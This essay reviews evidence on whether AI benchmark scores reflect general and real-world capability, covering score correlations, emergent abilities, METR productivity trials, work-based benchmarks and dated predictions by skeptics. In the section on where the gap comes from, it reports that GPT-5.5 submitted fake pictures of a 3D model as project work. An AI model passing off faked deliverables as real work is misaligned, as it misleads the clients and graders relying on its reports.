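Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

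Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across models simply because both rise over time. Suppose that writing and arithmetic are unrelated, but developers improve both by the same amount each year. If yearly averages have a standard deviation of 20 points and scores within a year have one of 10, the two scores correlate at 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8 across all models, even though they don't correlate within any single year.

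Krakauer therefore compared models from the same period. Across four tests, the average correlation was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so a trend over many years can't fully explain the correlation. It was only 0.43 for four models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. That might mean models were becoming more specialized, but four models are far too few to tell.

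Differences in model size also make scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training. More computing could improve one general ability or many separate ones. Most models also train on overlapping text from the internet, so they may learn the same facts and skills.

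Benchmark scores also depend on what developers train their models to do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied models trained on the kind of question a benchmark asks, but not on the actual test questions. A model with more of this training can look better than an equally capable one. The researchers suggest giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

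Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training before testing them on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks' rankings of the released models had contradicted one another, but they agreed more after this training. Unequal training can therefore also hide a common factor. This result favors the deep explanation, although it measures how well models perform after extra training rather than as released.

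Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation. In its data, the main component accounted for only about half the variation. A weaker second component separated models that were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced math from models with the opposite strengths. A colleague recognized the first group as Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the improvement apparently didn't carry over fully to math. The second component was only borderline significant, so this evidence is tentative.

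Desai and colleagues found that scores on a reasoning test often correlated as closely with scores on a knowledge test as with scores on another reasoning test, for models from both before and after October 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes this as a sign that the tests are redundant, but it could also be a sign of general ability. Either way, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

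### Did abilities appear suddenly?

If scores rise together and predictably, it is strange that some abilities seemed to appear from nowhere. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models failed at three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, then could suddenly do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

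In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring made improvements look sudden. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, so a steady rise in accuracy per digit from 50% to 90% would raise the score on five-digit answers from 3% to 59%. When they instead counted how many digits were wrong, GPT-3 improved smoothly with size. They also gave the models more questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect.

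Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many jumps. Over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough rule.

Jason Wei replied that in arithmetic the exact answer is what matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable, because the paper didn't explain how to tell in advance which measures would show a jump. These are fair points about usefulness, since a calculator that gets four of five digits right isn't useful, but they don't show that anything changed abruptly inside the models.

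Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered stronger evidence of a threshold. They trained more than 30 models and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the right answer followed the same pattern, even though that measure gives partial credit. But the rise after the threshold was gradual, so improvement seems to start late rather than happen suddenly.

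*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that jumps largely vanished once every model had the same training on the task, including some jumps that the scoring method couldn't explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

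The claim that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the apparent jumps has held up, but such scoring does not explain every jump. Neither finding supports those who doubted that the models had improved, because Schaeffer and colleagues disputed only how abruptly they had improved.

### Does any of this track general ability?

Raji and colleagues' claim about single benchmarks has held up. Even two tests that correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, share only about half their variation (0.73² = 0.53). Language models also improved on other tests for years without similar gains on ARC-AGI-1.

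Raji and colleagues also wrote that current methods of benchmarking "do not offer meaningful measures of general capabilities". This broader claim no longer holds if general ability means doing well on a wide range of tasks like those in existing tests. Scores from many benchmarks together track that ability well enough to predict results on some tasks outside the set.

It is still unclear whether one underlying ability produces the pattern. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they can't have practiced and checking whether the scores still follow the common factor. That is difficult while developers keep their training data secret. The factor also comes only from comparing models with each other, so it can't measure how close any of them is to a person.

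## Trials and measurements of real work

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but that doesn't show a high-scoring model is useful at work. Gary Marcus and other skeptics expected scores to overstate usefulness, and from 2025 several teams tested this directly. Some timed people doing real tasks with and without AI. Others asked the people who would normally receive the work, such as clients or software maintainers, whether they would accept it.

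### Felt speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

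The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The trial found an S of 0.19, a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. The table shows everyone's expectations on the same scale.

| | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without |
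|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers still believed AI had shortened their work by a fifth after it had lengthened it by nearly that much. The raw difference was even larger, with tasks averaging 134 minutes with AI and 100 without, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

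The experts' optimism had some basis. Earlier experiments had found speedups of 56% and 21%, but on tasks the experimenters set. In one experiment, programmers had to build a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most software work and probably common in training data.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest why the real tasks went differently. The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help, and some complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Some also said working with AI took less effort. This could help explain why they felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

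The trial can't show how AI affects people who are new to a project or starting one from scratch. Becker and colleagues say that large speedups in those settings would be consistent with their results. The trial is also weak evidence about later models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake, the same complaint Bowman had made about old reading tests.

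### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

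METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably also made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

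Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favor AI, it estimates a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% for the trial as a whole. The paper presents this as a way to explore the problem, not as a best guess.

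Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and those who did something else while an AI agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken. But the refusals don't prove that AI was saving time, since the developers in the first trial had also been sure that it was. Surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) considers them useful but flawed, because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately.

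Developers can't choose the tasks if everyone is given the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that a better model helped people more on this task. But the pilot had no group without AI, and a program's running time is as easy to score as most benchmarks.

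### Fixes that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, had tests that rejected some correct fixes. METR looked for the opposite error, fixes that pass the tests but that a project's maintainers wouldn't want. METR (2026) reported in March that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects had reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the second half of 2025.

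The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

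The models might have written acceptable code with feedback. Each had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study shows that reading a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real software problems" overestimates what the model will deliver without further help.

METR also asked whether the gap was growing. The table gives the difference between the test score and the maintainers' score, in percentage points.

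| Analysis | Average gap | Growth per year | Standard error of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |

The gap is large in every version, but the evidence that it was growing is weak. Among the leading models, the standard error is about three times the estimated growth. Even if the gap was growing, models may still have become more useful, because maintainers can approve more fixes each year while test scores rise even faster.

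### Half the jobs or one in forty?

In the fall of 2025, two benchmarks based on paid work gave very different impressions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

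*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Human reviewers compared each AI submission with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

The difference is probably due mainly to the kind of work. A typical GDPval task asks for a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and supplies the instructions and files. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio production and 3D modeling. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, the index's projects involve 72 file types and took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. An agent may have to use professional software and then look at or listen to the result. The length of the projects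 matters less than one might expect, because the time a person needs for a project is a poor predictor of whether AI will fail at it.

A stricter standard is a less likely explanation, because a client might accept work somewhat worse than an expert's, while in GDPval such work would lose. Averages can also hide bad failures. A model that slightly beats the expert half the time and produces something useless the other half would score 50% on GDPval, but few employers would want it working unsupervised.

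GDPval scores rose quickly. OpenAI's launch announcements gave 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. But the company published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. The Remote Labor Index started much lower and has risen more steeply:

| Date | System | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
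| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By July the harness included a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the client's instructions and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. Export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other models.

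Hinchcliffe warns that the index's score of 41.3% is not the share of jobs that AI could take over. The index covers a selection of freelance projects and leaves out most of what employment involves, such as legal responsibility and dealing with colleagues. The score has doubled roughly every three months, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Patients and their chatbots

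The people using AI in the software trials could recognize bad code. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues (2025) studied people without comparable expertise in medicine. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of medical problems, ten in all, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used any source they liked.

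| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group and much worse than the chatbot alone. The transcripts show that many people left out important details. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside other suggestions, and people didn't reliably pick the right one. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

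The trial raises the same doubt as GPT-4's bar exam result, because answering a complete question is only part of a professional's job. A doctor also has to find out what the patient hasn't mentioned. However, the participants weren't ill, and a worried patient might describe symptoms either more or less carefully than they did. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might do much better, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026.

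### Where the gap comes from

Unlike most benchmark questions, real requests often leave out information needed to answer them. OpenAI makes this point about open-source software, where the description of a problem is often the start of a long discussion between programmers. A test question made from the description alone omits that discussion. The developers in METR's first trial already knew much of this missing context, which made them faster and the AI's suggestions less useful.

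Automatic grading limits which tasks get into a benchmark. It also shapes what models learn, because developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever a program confirms that its answer is right. This works well for mathematics and code but is harder for choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

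Grading this work takes many of the same skills as doing it, and AI graders aren't yet reliable. When the Remote Labor Index team tested them, they gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model.

The remaining cause is how people use the tool. Patients leave out symptoms, and programmers use AI where it slows them down because they expect it to help. Better models can reduce some of these problems, for example by asking for missing details, but a benchmark that tests a model without a user can't measure that improvement.

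### Where things stood in late 2026

METR tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

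The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

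METR also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had questioned GPT-4's exam results in 2023, said these results did not surprise him. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

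Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer to whether AI could automate the organization was "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. A report can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable, so this figure isn't the share of tasks they completed. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The evidence comes from 11 tasks at one research organization, but the people grading the work knew exactly what they needed.

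Evidence from inside the AI companies is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant speedup in its overall AI progress. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much work those people did, so AI may still have saved them a lot of time.

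*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A model that completes 33-hour benchmark tasks 80% of the time would therefore match that rate only on OpenAI work that takes about an hour. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and employees don't give AI a random sample of their work. Still, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

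METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If that is right, AI is already very useful for at least one kind of skilled work. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The improvement is also largely in benchmark scores, so it can't show how much those scores overstate usefulness.

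### Did the scores carry over?

Skeptics' claim that high benchmark scores would not carry over to real work mostly held up in 2025. The main counterexample is GDPval, whose tasks included instructions and files that people often have to find themselves in real jobs. The claim was too strong for work where these are provided, and METR's first trial does not rule out that AI was already speeding up programmers on new or unfamiliar projects.

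As of 2026, the claim that better benchmark scores would bring little improvement in useful work no longer holds. Fable 5.2's result on the Remote Labor Index is hard to explain without such an improvement, even allowing for bigger budgets and better harnesses. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that scores overstate how much a model can do without help.

It is still unclear whether the gap is shrinking. Naam argues that it is growing, and METR's code reviews gave weak evidence for this, but the newest model in those reviews was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having the same maintainers review fixes by a model from late 2026 would be a fairly easy way to find out.

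## Dated predictions and bets

Some skeptics predicted what AI would fail to do, and a few gave a deadline. Most of the predictions on record are Gary Marcus's, because he has made them far more often than most critics.

### Marcus's case against deep learning

In January 2018 Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which lists ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor performance in unfamiliar situations. He suggested that the method might be nearing its limits. He wanted researchers to keep using it as "one tool among many" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and resourceful as a person. The other tools would include symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra.

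Marcus's main argument is that a system that depends on data does well in common situations and badly in unusual ones, while people can reason about things they have never seen. He makes this argument in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter from 2022. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla told to drive itself to its owner had hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

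The suggestion that deep learning would hit a wall has failed, because neural networks have improved enormously since 2018. The claim that deep learning needs other tools is harder to score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the ARC-AGI-3 games with the help of its own symbolic notes, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". The notes partly support him, as do the symbolic proofs that other models write in Lean. But Astra seems to have invented its notation, which suggests that a trained network can learn to use symbols without engineers building in a separate symbolic system. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so whether deep learning needs other tools remains open.

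### Questions that older models got wrong

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue short stories about everyday life. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." They published all their prompts, including those GPT-3 handled well, and were happy with fewer than half of the continuations. They concluded that GPT-3 understood little about the world. Current chatbots routinely handle stories like this one.

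In a June 2022 article in The Economist, Douglas Hofstadter reported asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, it was unaware of its own ignorance. But a reply on the forum LessWrong showed that GPT-3 could usually identify such questions if the prompt warned it to expect nonsense, so the lack of a warning apparently contributed to its original answers.

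Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a 2023 interview, he said that his beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. One person's alarm is weak evidence about what machines understand, but Hofstadter had warned about "clever tricks" in 2011 and had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's abilities.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim on a podcast in January 2022. He argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Before the end of that year, GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could correctly answer what happens to the object. Most of its training text was older than the podcast, so it can't have simply copied the answer from discussions of his example. LeCun could still say that the model doesn't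 really understand tables, but his claim that the information was missing from text was wrong.

### Predictions with a deadline

The 2022 letter to Musk contains five predictions about what AI will still be unable to do in 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the five. Others soon raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

The safest of the five predictions is probably that AI won't be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) cites an estimate by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that no humanoid robot in use was even 1% as productive as a person.

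In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't be, and listed 14 things he doubted AI could do by then, from babysitting to writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Marcus was right, but a single intellectual task that the best people could do and AI couldn't was enough to prove Musk wrong.

*2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts from several camps. In one, Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He did worse on mathematics, where he called a July 2025 forecast by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in the subject. By October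 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Marcus: deep learning may be approaching a wall | None | Neural networks kept improving | Failed |
| January 2018 | Marcus: reaching AGI will take other tools as well | None | Leading systems use symbolic tools, but their design is secret | Open |
| August 2020 | Marcus and Davis: GPT-3 has a poor grasp of everyday situations | None | Later models handle similar stories | Overtaken |
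| January 2022 | LeCun: no text-trained model will learn that an object moves with its table | Never | GPT-3.5 could answer the question | Failed |
| May 2022 | Marcus: Tesla won't ship a car that can drive itself anywhere | End of 2023 | It didn't | Borne out |
| May 2022 | Marcus: AI won't be able to watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on | 2029 | No decisive test | Open |
| May 2022 | Marcus: AI won't reliably answer questions about a novel, including what is implied | 2029 | No decisive test | Open |
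| May 2022 | Marcus: AI won't be a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 2029 | Robots remain far behind people | Open |
| May 2022 | Marcus: AI won't reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | 2029 | Much longer coding tasks, but still with errors | Open |
| May 2022 | Marcus: AI won't be able to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | 2029 | Fermat's Last Theorem and other proofs | Open, but likely to fail |
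| June 2022 | Hofstadter: GPT-3 has no idea when a question is nonsense | None | Warnings helped GPT-3, and later models need them less | Overtaken |
| April 2024 | Marcus: no AI will surpass the smartest individual people | End of 2025 | None did | Borne out |
| December 2024 | Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of the ten bet tasks | End of 2027 | See below | Open |
| By early 2025 | Marcus: no single system will do more than four of them | End of 2025 | Nobody demonstrated one | Borne out |
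| 2025 | Marcus: Schmidt's forecast for AI mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Schmidt's | Hundreds of problems solved by October 2026 | Failed |

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, expected rapid progress. That December he and Marcus made a bet on ten tasks taken from Marcus's earlier lists, excluding physical tasks. Under their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

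Brundage has staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. The loser will donate his stake to a charity of the winner's choice, and the winner will also donate his own, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. At these odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus and Brundage warn against reading the odds as a sign that Marcus lacks confidence.

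A panel that both men accept will decide. The tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. Each task is limited to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges are supposed to consider what is technically feasible, so a task doesn't count as a failure just because nobody has tried it.

All ten tasks are still open. The table shows the most relevant evidence as of early December 2026.

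| Task | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new movie, laugh at the right moments and summarize it without inventing anything | Models can answer questions about video, but sometimes do so without using it | A test on new movies |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Chatbots can discuss long documents | A test on new novels, with an agreed error rate |
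| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Fluent writing, but models still make things up | A comparison with New York Times obituaries |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter | A wide range of ordinary video games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Courts have penalized lawyers for filing cases that chatbots invented | A test of the best current systems with citation checking |
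| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours | Large programs that hold up to a thorough search for bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, with little or no human help | No widely accepted example | Fiction and nonfiction that qualified judges rate that highly |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human help | No widely accepted example | The same for a screenplay |
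| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | The Riemann proof and other mathematics | Less human guidance, and a ruling on whether mathematics counts |
| 10. Turn proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Fermat's Last Theorem and researchers' own papers | The agreed test on 20 papers |

Even if AI does the first six tasks and the tenth, Brundage would still need it to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Marcus may therefore win even if AI becomes very capable. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Yet forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

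### Was the count really zero?

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. The next day he said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. On September 4, Anthropic announced a result directly relevant to the tenth task.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude converted a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's first proof ran to 129 pages and depended on a great deal of earlier work.

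Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had five years of funding to formalize a different proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one Claude formalized. He compiled Claude's 13.4-million-line proof and ran a separate checking tool on it, and he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it is correct. The proof covers only prime exponents from 17 up, but earlier formal work had dealt with the smaller ones. Buzzard says the result shows a great deal about what AI can now formalize, but almost nothing new about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted.

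Formalizing one theorem does not show that an arbitrary proof can be formalized, and the run may have exceeded the bet's budget, since Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Other evidence suggests that formalization no longer takes a special project. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good" at proving theorems formally, but warns that formalizing everything in a hurry could do lasting damage.

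The tenth task looks close to done, but nobody has reported running the test that would settle whether it is. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, which doesn't prove success by itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run these systematically on OpenAI's papers. The bet's judges would also have to confirm that the AI had translated each theorem correctly.

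The fourth task is also closer to being met than "zero" suggests. Marcus knew of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result when he wrote, and called it "great and impressive". The ARC-AGI-3 games match the part of the task about original puzzles well, but "almost any new video game" would also include fast action games and long adventures.

The strongest candidate for the ninth task came after Marcus's count. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that Claude could not have found it without Alpöge's guidance. This objection is reasonable under the bet's rule about human involvement. He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, as brute force that didn't carry over to much else. This comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude does many other kinds of work.

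Marcus was right that nobody had shown a system passing any of the ten tasks in full. But the bet is about what is feasible, and the Fermat proof already existed when he wrote, though he couldn't have known that. A fairer count in September would have been none confirmed and one or two within reach.

### A bet that ended early

Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the bet's tenth task, made his own bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he was at least 75% confident. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose, and he has since conceded.

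The claim was subjective too, since it depended on Litt's opinion of the papers. But he was a good judge of the mathematics, and he ruled against himself years before the deadline. Marcus and Brundage's bet needs a panel partly because few people could judge films, legal briefs and number theory equally well.

### Vague words and later repairs

Several of Marcus's forecasts depend on words such as "reliably", and he never attached an error rate to them. "Bug-free" is clearer but extremely strict. If a system makes one mistake per 5,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent, a 10,000-line program will have no bugs only about 14% of the time, and few human programmers could promise a better rate.

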